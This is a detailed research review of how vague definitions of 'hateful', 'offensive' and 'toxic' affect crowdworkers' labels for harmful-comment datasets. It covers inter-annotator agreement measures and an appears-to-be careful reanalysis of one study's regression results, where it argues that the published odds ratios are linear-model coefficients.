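# How vague definitions of harmful content shape what annotators label

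## What are annotators asked to label, and what is left undefined?

Software that detects abusive comments usually learns from examples that people have labeled. These people, called annotators, read each comment and decide whether a harm category such as "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic" applies to it. Many are crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but researchers also recruit students, and some label the comments themselves. The annotator typically sees one comment, a sentence or so explaining each harm category, and a few answers to choose from. A classifier, the program trained on these labels to sort new comments, then learns whatever the annotators took each category to mean.

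People disagree about these labels, so most projects collect several judgements on each comment and keep the majority label, the one that most annotators chose. If three annotators out of five vote "toxic", the project labels the comment toxic and discards the other two votes. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowdworkers sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither, with three or more workers on every tweet. Majorities chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets, but the workers were unanimous about it for only 1.3%. So for about three quarters of the tweets with the majority label "hate speech", at least one worker chose a different label.

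### Three definitions and where they came from

Davidson and colleagues wrote their definition of hate speech after looking at laws in countries such as Britain, Canada and France and at the rules of Facebook and Twitter. It covers language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult the members of the group". They decided against limiting it to threats and incitement because that would exclude a large share of hate speech. They also wanted to exclude slurs that people use in everyday talk or when quoting rap lyrics. The crowdworkers received the definition, a paragraph of explanation, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. They received no definition of "offensive", although 76% of the tweets ended up with that label.

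Later researchers filled the gap with a sentence from somewhere else. Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018), in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, described a competition in which teams built classifiers for offensive German tweets. They opened with what they presented as the common definition of offensive language: "hurtful, derogatory or obscene comments made by one person to another person". Siegel (2018), in *GermEval Task 2018*, had already put the sentence in the call for participants that March. It was background, though, and not the labelling rule. The three organisers labelled 8,541 tweets themselves, using much longer descriptions of three kinds of offence:

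- profanity, which is swearing aimed at nobody in particular;
- insult, where the tweet clearly sets out to offend someone;
- abuse, which degrades a person as the representative of a despised group, or as something less than human.

These rules do not fit the opening sentence, because they count swearing as offensive even when it is aimed at no one, and such swearing is hardly a comment "by one person to another person".

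The introductory sentence nevertheless later became an instruction to crowdworkers. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed part of a set of 3,481 comments that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The team behind that dataset needed a definition of "offensive", found none in Davidson and colleagues, and used the one from the German competition. The version that the crowdworkers saw lacked the words about one person addressing another, which were probably the easiest part to check.

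The label "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its Perspective API, a free service that scores comments, launched in 2017 and shuts down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Under the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will also probably prompt someone to leave the discussion, so a comment has to meet both conditions. But the launch post, Google's *When computers learn to swear*, described scores based on similarity to comments that people had called toxic *or* likely to make someone leave. Conversation AI, the research project behind the model, used the same "or". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also found that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label for either rudeness or the expected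 effect alone. A rude remark that would drive nobody away therefore counts as toxic under the scheme, even though it doesn't meet the published definition.

Who is supposed to leave also changes from version to version. It is "someone" on Jigsaw's page, "you" in another version that Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues list, and "people" in the instructions that Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave annotators for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. The crowdworkers who labelled the 3,481 comments were told that a toxic comment is likely to make "readers want to leave", which sets a lower bar than leaving. Annotators can answer the "you" version from their own reaction, but "people" or "readers" requires them to predict how strangers would react.

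### What an annotator can check

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues sorted the phrases in these definitions by where the evidence for them would come from. Comment features are what an annotator can observe in the text, such as a threat, sarcasm, particular words, or whom the comment addresses. Author-based features concern the writer's intention, and audience-based features concern the effect on readers. The annotators had no information about either. The table follows their sorting for the versions the crowdworkers saw, except for the last column, which this report adds.

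| Harm category | Phrase | Kind of feature | What the annotator has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "expresses hatred" | Author-based | Wording that suggests a feeling |
| Hateful | "towards a targeted group", "the members of the group" | Comment feature | Whom the comment is about |
| Hateful | "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" | Author-based | A guess at the writer's purpose |
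| Offensive | "hurtful, derogatory" | Audience-based | A guess at how readers would feel |
| Offensive | "obscene" | Comment feature | The words, with no test for obscenity |
| Toxic | "rude, disrespectful" | Audience-based | Tone and wording, but no reader's reaction |
| Toxic | "unreasonable" | Author-based | The argument, if there is one |
| Toxic | "likely to make readers want to leave a discussion" | Audience-based | Nothing |

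Some of this sorting is debatable. "Derogatory" appears as an intention in one definition and as an effect in another. Most people would call rudeness at least partly a property of the words, and "unreasonable" could describe a bad argument as well as a bad motive. Still, moving a few phrases between columns would not change the overall result much. On the strict reading, only two criteria in the three definitions concern the text itself, namely whether it targets a group and whether it is obscene.

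Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues use "nested term" for a word or phrase inside a definition that itself needs defining. Their main example is "obscene". Looking it up does not help much, because one published definition they collected describes obscenity as "the use of rude words or offensive expressions". An annotator trying to understand "offensive" would therefore be sent to "obscene" and then back to "offensive". "Group" has a similar problem. Davidson and colleagues' definition does not list which groups count, whereas other authors name race, religion, sexual orientation and so on. One comment in the crowdsourced set joked about getting anti-vaxxers bitten by vipers, and the majority label was hateful. It is unclear whether opponents of vaccination are a "targeted group" in the intended sense.

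The longest nested term is the one about leaving a discussion. To make it something annotators can check, a project would have to define leaving (nobody posts after the comment? one participant never returns?) and show them the rest of the thread. Some evidence also suggests that the phrase describes toxic comments badly. A 2021 study of Twitter by Saveski, Roy and Roy, cited by both Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues, found that toxic conversations tend to produce larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. Hartmann and colleagues add an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Neither result rules out that some readers leave, and those who leave quietly don't appear in reply trees. But an annotator who took the phrase literally would have no way to apply it, and one who guessed from experience might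 well be wrong.

### Vague, ambiguous, or a matter of values

Annotators can disagree over an undefined word for three quite different reasons, and people often run them together.

Some comments are clearly rude and others clearly polite, but "rude" is a vague term, and no fact about English settles the cases in between. In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) examined 60 posts that five annotators had labelled "toxic" by three votes to two. The researchers judged it subjective whether 41 of the posts were insults. In one post, a Wikipedia editor told another to be quiet and called that person's edits uncivil and ridiculous. Twelve of the 60 posts had a non-human target, such as edits, and it is unclear whether ridiculing someone's work insults the person.

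An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Hurtful" can mean that the writer wanted to hurt or that a reader got hurt, and a clumsy remark by a well-meaning person is hurtful only in the second sense. "Leave a discussion" can mean to stop posting, to stop reading, or to quit the site. Whoever writes the definition can resolve the ambiguity by picking one meaning. The best available remedy for vagueness is to draw a line somewhere and give examples on both sides of it, because picking a meaning does not resolve it.

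Annotators may also agree on what a word means but, because their values differ, disagree about what deserves the label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults, and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. Defining the word more clearly will not remove these differences, so a project has to either record them, which researchers call descriptive annotation, or override them with a fixed rule, which they call prescriptive annotation.

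Real data often mixes vagueness, ambiguity and differences in values. Groups of annotators may disagree even when they share the same values, for example because someone who rarely hears African American English misreads it. A vague definition also gives values more influence, since annotators who find no line in the instructions have to draw their own. As a rough guide, vagueness should make annotators waver on borderline comments, with even the same person choosing different labels on different days. An ambiguous term should split annotators into groups that agree once someone specifies the meaning. If the groups still disagree after the term is clearly defined, values are the more likely cause.

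### How the definitions overlap

A project that wants to borrow a better definition has many to choose from, but they conflict. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compared how 23 papers used and related those four words. The organisers of the 2018 German competition treated abuse as one part of offensive language, but a paper published a year later with the same first author, Wiegand, used the two as synonyms. Fortuna and colleagues (2020) treated toxicity as a subset of offensiveness, while Risch and colleagues (2021) did the reverse. Both can be right only if the two words mean the same thing. Definitions of "abusive" range from ascribing a shameful social identity to somebody, in the German rules, to "a tweet sounding dangerous" in another paper.

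Pachinger and colleagues also collected the examples that the papers gave for each category, and found considerable overlap between offensive, toxic and uncivil. Part of that overlap arose because they first merged words they considered very similar, such as "disrespectful" with "rude" and "derogatory" with "pejorative". They acknowledge that this is not a structured review and may miss some uses. They also appear to have made an error with Davidson and colleagues, whose description of *hate speech*, as speech that targets disadvantaged social groups in a potentially harmful way, they list under "offensive". Davidson and colleagues left "offensive" undefined. If specialists who are trying to separate the terms can confuse them, crowdworkers with a one-line definition probably will too.

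*"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) compares rival definitions and shows that they can be circular. One definition of "hateful" includes offensive language and toxicity, while one definition of "toxic" includes offensive or abusive language. By 2025, Pachinger and colleagues were using "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably in their dataset, on the ground that no widely accepted distinction exists.

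### Agreement beyond chance, and odds ratios

If definitions leave this much open, annotators should often disagree, and one needs a way to measure how often. The plain percentage of agreement misleads when a category is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of comments on which two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose both read the same 100 comments and each marks 10 as hateful, with 5 marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so $P_o$ is 0.90. Two people marking 10% of comments at random would both mark 1% and both leave 81% unmarked, so $P_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. If each had marked half the comments, the same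 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but allows any number of annotators and missing answers, which suits crowdsourced data, where each worker sees only a fraction of the comments. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues note that social scientists conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Work on harmful comments tends to fall short of that. Pachinger and colleagues report an alpha of 0.57 for their 2025 dataset and cite 0.51 and 0.45 from comparable projects. Wiegand and colleagues, with long rules and only three expert annotators, reached a kappa of 0.66 after dropping 60 of the 300 test tweets as incomprehensible or unsuitable. Davidson and colleagues give a 92% agreement score supplied by the crowdsourcing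 platform, but no figure that they describe as corrected for chance. Adding up the tweets on which their annotators were unanimous gives only about 66% of the total.

High agreement between annotators would not show that their labels are valid, meaning that they capture the intended concept. Two annotators who labelled a text "hateful" whenever it contained a swearword, and only then, would have a kappa of 1, even if many of those texts were not hateful.

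Studies of what annotators respond to often report odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and a value of 1 means no difference. If annotators called 20% of plain comments toxic and 30% of sarcastic ones, the difference in probability would be 10 percentage points and the odds ratio about 1.7. If they called only 1% of plain comments toxic, the same odds ratio would mean they called about 1.7% of sarcastic ones toxic, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

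An odds ratio very close to 1 can still be statistically significant in a big dataset. Goyal and colleagues collected 382,500 annotations and found that the odds of a toxic rating from their comparison group were 0.957 times those from LGBTQ annotators. If the LGBTQ annotators had rated 20% of comments toxic, the comparison group would have rated about 19.3% toxic.

Researchers get odds ratios from a logistic regression by raising *e* to the power of each coefficient. Linear regression coefficients are differences in probability, so the same calculation produces numbers that only look like odds ratios. For the 10-point gap for sarcasm, it would give 1.11 instead of 1.7.

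## Which features did annotators use to tell hateful, offensive and toxic apart?

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues studied which features crowdworkers rely on when a definition gives them little to check. They closely read several hundred comments that crowdworkers had already labelled, recorded traits such as sarcasm, threats and name-calling, and used regression to see which traits went with which label. They concluded that workers tend to label aggressive comments offensive and sarcastic or threatening comments toxic, while insults and name-calling are associated with all three labels. The data support most of this, but the contrast between "offensive" and "toxic" depends on small subsets of comments, and the effect sizes in the published table are probably mislabelled as odds ratios.

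### Where the labels came from

Researchers collected these labels for the *H|O|T Speech Metric*, a project of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, and not to study definitions. The metric estimates the percentage of comments on top news stories that people would label hateful, offensive or toxic. The project scores comments with a classifier and needs human judgements to correct the scores. In November 2021 the researchers paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label comments posted that August on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in response to political news. Wu, Schöpke-Gonzalez and others released the labels as a dataset in 2023.

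Harmful comments are rare, so the researchers used classifier scores to pick a sample in which they expected about half the comments to be harmful. Five workers from a pool of 608 judged each of the 3,481 comments, which works out at about 29 comments per worker. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which uses the toxicity labels from this exercise, describes the conditions. Workers needed at least 1,000 earlier jobs with 98% accepted, could label up to 100 comments in batches of ten, and earned a target rate of $15 an hour. They first read the definitions and five practice comments with experts' answers, then had to get every qualifying question right. (There were four questions in this account and three in the 2025 paper.)

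Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues report that the right answers to those questions were labels from three existing classifiers, which the researchers had checked. Someone with a very different idea of "toxic" could therefore fail and never join the pool. The questions were meant to have clear answers, so they probably kept out careless workers more than dissenting ones. Still, any effect on the pool would have favoured people who agreed with the classifiers, which is awkward for a study of what such classifiers detect.

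Each worker answered yes or no for all three harm categories on every comment. According to Li and colleagues, who later put the same question to ChatGPT, workers were asked whether they thought a comment was, for example, toxic, and were told that a comment is toxic "if you perceive that it" meets the definition. This wording requests the worker's own view, which is called descriptive annotation, so two workers who disagreed could both have been following the instructions. Li and colleagues also explain that the definition of "offensive" differed from the German original because the researchers wanted to keep only the parts that set it apart from "hateful". However, they kept "derogatory", which appears in both definitions.

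### How far the labels overlap

By majority label, the comments fell into these groups:

| Majority labels | Comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2,381 |
| Offensive and toxic | 359 |
| Hateful, offensive and toxic | 263 |
| Offensive only | 196 |
| Toxic only | 141 |
| Hateful only | 57 |
| Hateful and offensive | 44 |
| Hateful and toxic | 40 |

Workers gave at least one label to 1,100 comments, or 32%, well below the half expected from the classifier scores. Of the 803 toxic comments, 622 were also offensive, compared with about 199 if the two labels had been unrelated. Of the 404 hateful comments, 347 also had another label. But 394 comments had exactly one label, so workers did not treat the three words as synonyms.

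Asking all three questions together may have affected how much the labels overlapped. A worker who disliked a comment could easily have ticked all three. But workers who saw three similar questions in a row might also have assumed that the labels differed, and so used them more selectively than they otherwise would have. The data can't show which effect was stronger.

Majority voting also makes the single-label groups look more distinct than they are. A comment with three votes for "toxic" and two for "offensive" counts as toxic only, but one more vote for "offensive" would have put it among the 359 comments with both labels. This matters because the study's clearest contrasts come from these groups.

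### What the researchers recorded

Three of the researchers built a codebook, a set of written rules for recording features of a text. Two of them separately read 60 comments that at least one worker had labelled harmful, compared notes, and went on to another 60. The third then joined one of them in reading 100 more, and their discussion added two further features. They settled disagreements by discussing and refining the rules, and they report no figure for how often they agreed. In the end they coded 909 comments for five features:

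- directedness: whether the comment is aimed at anything, and if so at a group, an individual or a behaviour;
- pronoun use: first, second or third person;
- behaviour: name-calling, insult, accusation, threat, misinformation or none of these ("benign");
- communication style: aggressive, assertive, passive or passive-aggressive;
- sarcasm: present or absent.

The statistical analysis covers only the 823 directed comments. There were just 87 undirected comments, and the codes for target and pronouns don't apply to them.

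Some of these codes have unexpected meanings. "Threat" covers any suggestion that physical harm to somebody would be desirable. In the paper's example, a Twitter user welcomed the news that a man had caught an illness, evidently Covid-19, and hoped he would reconsider sending children to school without masks. The researchers coded the tweet as a threat and as aggressive, but not as sarcastic. Few people would ordinarily call that a threat, and "wishing harm on someone" would describe the code better. Name-calling requires a specific term of abuse, whereas an insult derides someone without one.

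The codebook's definitions also contain terms that need interpreting. An aggressive comment expresses feelings "in a way that violates the rights of others", but it is hard to say which rights a rude tweet violates. Sarcasm has a dictionary definition that includes the purpose of hurting someone's feelings or criticising in a humorous way, so applying it requires guessing the writer's intent. The researchers therefore sometimes had to go by their impressions, as the crowdworkers did. If a researcher found a comment aggressive for the same reasons that five workers found it offensive, the correlation between the two labels is partly due to people giving the same reaction different names.

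The study also has no code for swearing or obscenity, the only textual feature that the definition of "offensive" mentions. In the paper's example of an offensive-only comment, the commenter asks how the people at CNN can stomach "this horse crap". Workers may have noticed the aggression or the word "crap", and the study could not separate the two.

### Did clearer definitions produce more agreement?

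Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues predicted that workers would agree more about "hateful" and "offensive" than about "toxic", because the definitions of the first two mention something observable in the comment. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.5 for every category, which by the usual convention is too low for even tentative conclusions.

Agreement was highest for "offensive", as the authors had predicted, but the differences were small. The 95% confidence interval for "offensive" (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) overlapped with both of the others, and the interval for "hateful" contained the whole interval for "toxic". The authors call their prediction weakly met, which seems generous. The definition of "hateful" refers most plainly to the text, since it requires a targeted group, yet agreement on "hateful" was not distinguishable from agreement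 on "toxic".

Their predictions about "obscene" are also in tension. When predicting agreement, they count it as a specific feature that workers can identify. When predicting which traits go with "offensive", they say that workers will interpret it in too many ways for it to be useful. Both could be partly true, but then it is unclear how the definition of "offensive" should have affected agreement.

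### What the published "odds ratios" probably are

The paper tests the remaining predictions with a regression for each label and each combination of labels. Its equation is for logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, and its results table lists values labelled as odds ratios. But some numbers in the table are impossible for a logistic model of this kind.

The clearest case is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the logarithm of a probability, which can't exceed 1, so the log-likelihood can't exceed 0. But the table has positive log-likelihoods for four of the eleven outcomes, including 355.09 for hateful-only comments and 91.73 for toxic-only ones. Linear regression can produce positive values because it treats the outcome as continuous and uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.

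One can check this on the simplest model, which has no predictors and only estimates the overall share $p$ of comments with the label. With $n$ comments, of which $k$ have the label, the two kinds of regression give:

$$\ln L_{\text{logistic}} = k\ln p + (n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

$$\ln L_{\text{linear}} = -\frac{n}{2}\left[\ln\big(2\pi\,p(1-p)\big)+1\right]$$

For hateful-only comments, $n$ is 823, $k$ is 21 and $p$ is 0.0255. The logistic formula gives −97.8 and the linear formula gives 352.41. The paper's appendix has 352.41. The linear formula also reproduces the appendix figures for the other ten outcomes to two decimal places, provided one swaps the published totals for "offensive" and "toxic". (Those totals do seem to be the wrong way round. Adding up the subgroups gives 288 offensive and 281 toxic comments, not the reverse.)

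The constants fit the same explanation. In a logistic model, the constant expressed as an odds ratio would be the odds for a comment with none of the listed traits. The table gives 1.028 for hateful-only comments, which would mean a probability of about 51%, but only 2.55% of the comments were hateful-only. If 1.028 is instead *e* raised to a difference in probability, its natural logarithm is 0.028, or 2.8%, which is close to the actual share.

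This could easily have happened because the authors used R's standard statistics package. According to R Documentation's *Fitting Generalized Linear Models*, the package's model-fitting function fits a linear model unless the user asks for another kind. It also counts one extra parameter for linear models, and the appendix lists two parameters for the models without predictors, where a logistic model would have one. The authors do not state any of this, and it is an inference from the published tables, but it is hard to think of another explanation for eleven matching numbers.

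The results are still usable, because a linear model is a rough but legitimate way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes. The natural logarithm of each published "odds ratio" gives a difference in probability. For threats and toxicity, 1.411 becomes 0.344, so a comment with a threat was about 34 percentage points more likely to be toxic than a similar comment without one. For sarcasm among toxic-only comments, 1.255 becomes 0.227, or about 23 points.

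These effects are much larger than they appear from the published numbers. An odds ratio of 1.255 would make sarcasm a minor influence, but going from, say, 4% to 27% is a 23-point rise and a true odds ratio of nearly 9. The significance tests are less certain than they appear in the table, though, because ordinary linear regression assumes that the errors have the same spread everywhere, and yes-or-no data violate that assumption. The results for the smallest groups are the most doubtful.

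### Which traits went with which label

The table below converts the main results into percentage points. The first three rows compare each style with the aggressive style, so a negative number means aggressive comments got the label more often. An asterisk marks p below 0.05, meaning a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the trait made no difference. A dash means that model did not include the trait.

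| Trait | Hateful (148) | Offensive (288) | Toxic (281) | Offensive only (59) | Toxic only (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, not aggressive | −15* | −31* | −20* | −6* | +5* |
| Passive, not aggressive | −20* | −37* | −4 | −8 | +29* |
| Passive-aggressive, not aggressive | −11* | −25* | −17* | −1 | +6* |
| Sarcasm | −3 | −7 | +17* | −6 | +23* |
| Threat | +14* | +11 | +34* | – | +16* |
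| Name-calling | +24* | +27* | +31* | – | +1 |
| Insult | +13* | +12* | +14* | – | 0 |
| Accusation | +17* | 0 | +8 | – | +1 |
| Aimed at a group or individual | +29 | +22 | +43* | – | +12 |

Name-calling and insults raised the chance of every label by similar amounts, so they indicate that a comment is harmful but do little to separate the categories. They made almost no difference to whether a comment was labelled only as toxic. Comments containing them were more likely to get several labels at once, and name-calling raised the chance of two or more labels by about 32 percentage points.

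As predicted, traits outside the definitions were associated with every label. This is unsurprising, because almost any unpleasant behavior in a comment would correlate with almost any word for an unpleasant comment. These traits also aren't far outside the definitions. "Insult" is in the definition of "hateful", and calling someone names is a clear example of "rude, disrespectful".

Sarcasm is more informative because it went with "toxic" and not with the other two labels. The definitions don't mention it. But few comments were sarcastic. For hateful-only comments, the authors kept sarcasm as the only predictor, and the logarithms of the constant and of the sarcasm coefficient are 2.8% and −2.8%. These cancel out, which implies that all 21 hateful-only comments were non-sarcastic. Since 21 is 2.8% of 750, only 70 to 75 of the 823 comments were sarcastic. If, ignoring the other traits in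 the model, about 27% of those were toxic-only, the finding rests on roughly 20 comments.

Threats, in the codebook's wide sense, were also most strongly associated with "toxic". They raised the chance of "hateful" by 14 points and of "offensive" by 11, though the second increase could be due to chance. We can't tell whether threats separate "toxic" from "offensive" in the single-label groups, because the authors dropped threats from the offensive-only model. For that group and three other small ones, they chose predictors partly by checking which were significant, which makes the remaining predictors look more reliable than they are. They also count p below 0.1 as significant. The full table has about 120 estimates, so around a dozen would pass that test by luck even if no trait mattered. The sarcasm and threat results for "toxic" are among the safer ones, with p below 0.01.

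The definition of "hateful" requires a targeted group, so comments aimed at groups should be labelled hateful more often. This is the definitions' most direct prediction, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The authors report that the expectation was strongly met, yet the regression combines groups with individuals, even though the definition was meant to exclude attacks on one person. The estimate for "hateful" only reached p below 0.1, while the one for "toxic", whose definition mentions no target, was larger and passed the stricter threshold. The comparison group is also unclear. The table has separate estimates for behaviours and for groups or individuals, which together should cover every directed comment, and its notes don't identify what is left over. For "hateful", the estimate for groups or individuals exceeds the one for behaviours by only about 8 points. The analysis therefore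 could not detect whether workers followed or ignored the words "targeted group".

### Is "toxic" less aggressive than "offensive"?

The paper's summary describes toxic comments as less likely to be aggressive, but this is true only of the 50 toxic-only comments. Among all 281 comments, aggressive ones were 20 points more likely to be toxic than assertive ones and 17 points more likely than passive-aggressive ones. The paper mentions this reversal, but not in its summary.

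Comments labelled only "toxic" look mild because aggressiveness was associated even more strongly with "offensive" than with "toxic". Excluding every comment also labelled offensive or hateful therefore removes most of the aggressive ones.

The linear coefficients show this. Compared with assertive comments, aggressive ones were about 12 points more likely to be labelled offensive and toxic but not hateful, about 12 points more likely to get all three labels, and 5 points less likely to be labelled only toxic. Each toxic comment has exactly one combination of labels, so these differences roughly add up to the difference for toxic comments overall (19 points compared with 20). Workers called aggressive comments both toxic and offensive, and a few milder ones only toxic, so they did not think of toxicity as calm.

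The same addition for threats gives 16 points for toxic-only comments, 13 for comments with all three labels and 4 for comments that were offensive and toxic. About half of the association between threats and toxicity therefore comes from comments that workers judged toxic but neither offensive nor hateful, as does nearly all of the association between sarcasm and toxicity. This is fair evidence that some workers used "toxic" for a kind of nastiness that "offensive" did not quite cover. But a classifier trained on all the toxic comments would mostly learn from aggressive comments and name-calling, because few of the toxic comments are toxic-only.

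### How much came from the workers themselves

Some workers use a label much more often than others. To account for this, the authors calculated how often each worker had used a label, averaged the rates of the five workers who judged a comment, and added that average to the regression. They call the result the rater effect. They expected it to matter most for "toxic", whose definition gives workers the least to check.

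The published rater effects are 7.298 for "toxic", 5.750 for "hateful" and 4.690 for "offensive". They are by far the largest coefficients for these three labels, but comparing them with the others is misleading because the scales differ. The coefficient for a trait such as sarcasm compares comments with and without it. The rater effect compares five workers who never use the label with five who always do, and no study would recruit either group. The paper's conclusion that the rater effect has the highest magnitude of all the predictors rests on this comparison. Converted as before, a 10-point rise in the workers' average rate of using the label went with a rise of about 20 points in the chance of a majority label for "toxic", 17 for "hateful" and 15 for "offensive". The gap between the categories looks much smaller on this scale.

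Majority voting alone can produce slopes of that size. Suppose five workers answer at random without reading the comment. If each says yes 30% of the time, a majority will say yes to 16% of comments. If each says yes 40% of the time, a majority will say yes to 32%. A 10-point rise in the individual yes rate therefore produces a rise of about 15 points in the majority yes rate.

The formula, as published, also seems to include the comment whose label the model is trying to explain, so each vote counts a little on both sides of the equation. This hardly matters for a worker who labelled 29 comments, but it could for someone who labelled a single batch of ten.

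The results show that labels in all three categories depend on which workers happen to get a comment. Working out how much they depend on the workers, compared with what is in the comment, would require knowing how widely the workers' rates varied, which the authors don't report. They describe their results on whether "toxic" depends most on the worker as ambiguous, which is fair.

### Were threats and sarcasm stand-ins for the undefined phrases?

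To explain why these two traits were linked to "toxic", Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that workers who could not tell whether a comment would make readers want to leave may have looked for a threat instead, since a threat would plausibly drive people away. Workers might likewise have used sarcasm to judge whether a comment was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". If so, they decided for themselves which comment features matched the terms in the definition, and those features became part of what "toxic" meant in the data.

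The authors call this only a possibility, because nobody asked the workers how they had interpreted the phrases. They recommend further research on whether behaviours and communication styles can substitute for such terms. Their decision tree for people who want to reuse an existing classifier therefore includes a check for nested terms.

The guess is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Workers may have reserved "offensive" for crude language and labelled cutting remarks without swearing as toxic for lack of a better label. This is hard to rule out because there was no code for swearing. Or they may have paid little attention to the definitions and used the words in their everyday sense, since people do call sarcastic colleagues toxic even if they never swear. It also isn't obvious why threats would make readers want to leave but insults and name-calling, which had no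 effect on the toxic-only group, would not. And the paper's sample of a toxic-only comment, which urges Canadians to kick a lying and cheating leader out of power, is not an obvious example of either trait.

An earlier preprint, *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* (2023), made a stronger claim, starting with its title. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, who then included Paul Resnick, used Venn diagrams, content analysis and comparisons of information gain, a measure of how much one variable helps to predict another. They reported that annotators do not use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" interchangeably. The results from the single-label groups support that finding. They also attributed much of the difference to features of the definitions and to the annotators' individual characteristics.

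Labels of this kind don't fully support the claim about definitions, because every worker saw "offensive" and "toxic" with the same respective definitions. If workers called sarcastic comments toxic, they could have been responding to the definition's phrase about leaving a discussion or to the word "toxic" itself. Separating these effects would require an experiment that varies the words and the definitions independently.

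## What do annotators fall back on in other datasets?

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues linked aggressive comments to the label "offensive", and sarcastic or threatening comments to "toxic". Their results come from one pool of crowdworkers reading comments on American political news. Other researchers have looked at similar features in newspaper comments, Wikipedia discussions, tweets, and text written by language models. Because they used different labels and codebooks, and most were studying other questions, their work is only a loose check on the finding. It supports the idea that insults and hostility influence how annotators label content, and that swearing does too, but in a more complicated way. It adds little on threats, and the datasets conflict on sarcasm.

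### What an open-ended instruction leaves ambiguous

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind had 49 annotators judge text that language models had written to continue a human's opening. Under the instructions, which the researchers adapted from Jigsaw's, a continuation was toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave a discussion or stop sharing their views. Annotators had about an hour of training, worked examples, and short descriptions of profanity, insults, threats and negativity about identity groups.

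They still found the instructions ambiguous about many kinds of text:

- sarcasm and satire;
- quotations of toxic text, even by someone who disagrees with it;
- neutral reporting on war, crime and other sensitive subjects;
- rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis;
- discriminatory political opinions;
- reclaimed slurs, when nobody knows who is speaking;
- sexual content, from health education to flirtation;
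- text that only half makes sense.

Often there was also too little context to tell whether a passage was toxic at all.

Few of these are borderline cases of rudeness. For a quotation, annotators must decide whether the words count as the speaker's own, and for an insult to Nazis, whether the target's behaviour excuses it. A one-line rule could settle each question, but a finer scale of rudeness would not. Welbl and colleagues expected such rules to raise agreement but did not test this. Agreement on their standard model's text had an alpha of 0.49.

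The researchers asked annotators to choose "I'm not sure" when in doubt, but annotators gave that answer in only about 1% of judgements. They must have settled most of the ambiguous cases themselves, and the labels don't show how. For example, two annotators who followed opposite rules of their own about quotations would both have looked certain.

### Swearing

The study of hateful, offensive and toxic comments had no code for swearing. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when annotators judge texts by their words alone. They relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets: Jigsaw's comments, the hate speech dataset HateXplain, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose original annotators also described the biased implications of each post. Under the "strict" reading, a text was offensive if it contained any word on the annotator's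 own mental list of offensive words. Under the "relaxed" reading, annotators judged the meaning, so a text could be offensive without containing any of those words.

The two readings gave the same label to 95 of the Jigsaw texts, 87 of the HateXplain texts and 59 of the Social Bias texts. The Jigsaw figure means little, because only nine of those texts were offensive by their original labels. In the Social Bias sample, 41 labels differed, even though the number of offensive texts rose only from 40 on the strict reading to 51 on the relaxed one. Roughly 25 texts became offensive when meaning was considered, and about 15 stopped being offensive. Kappa between the two readings is only about 0.22.

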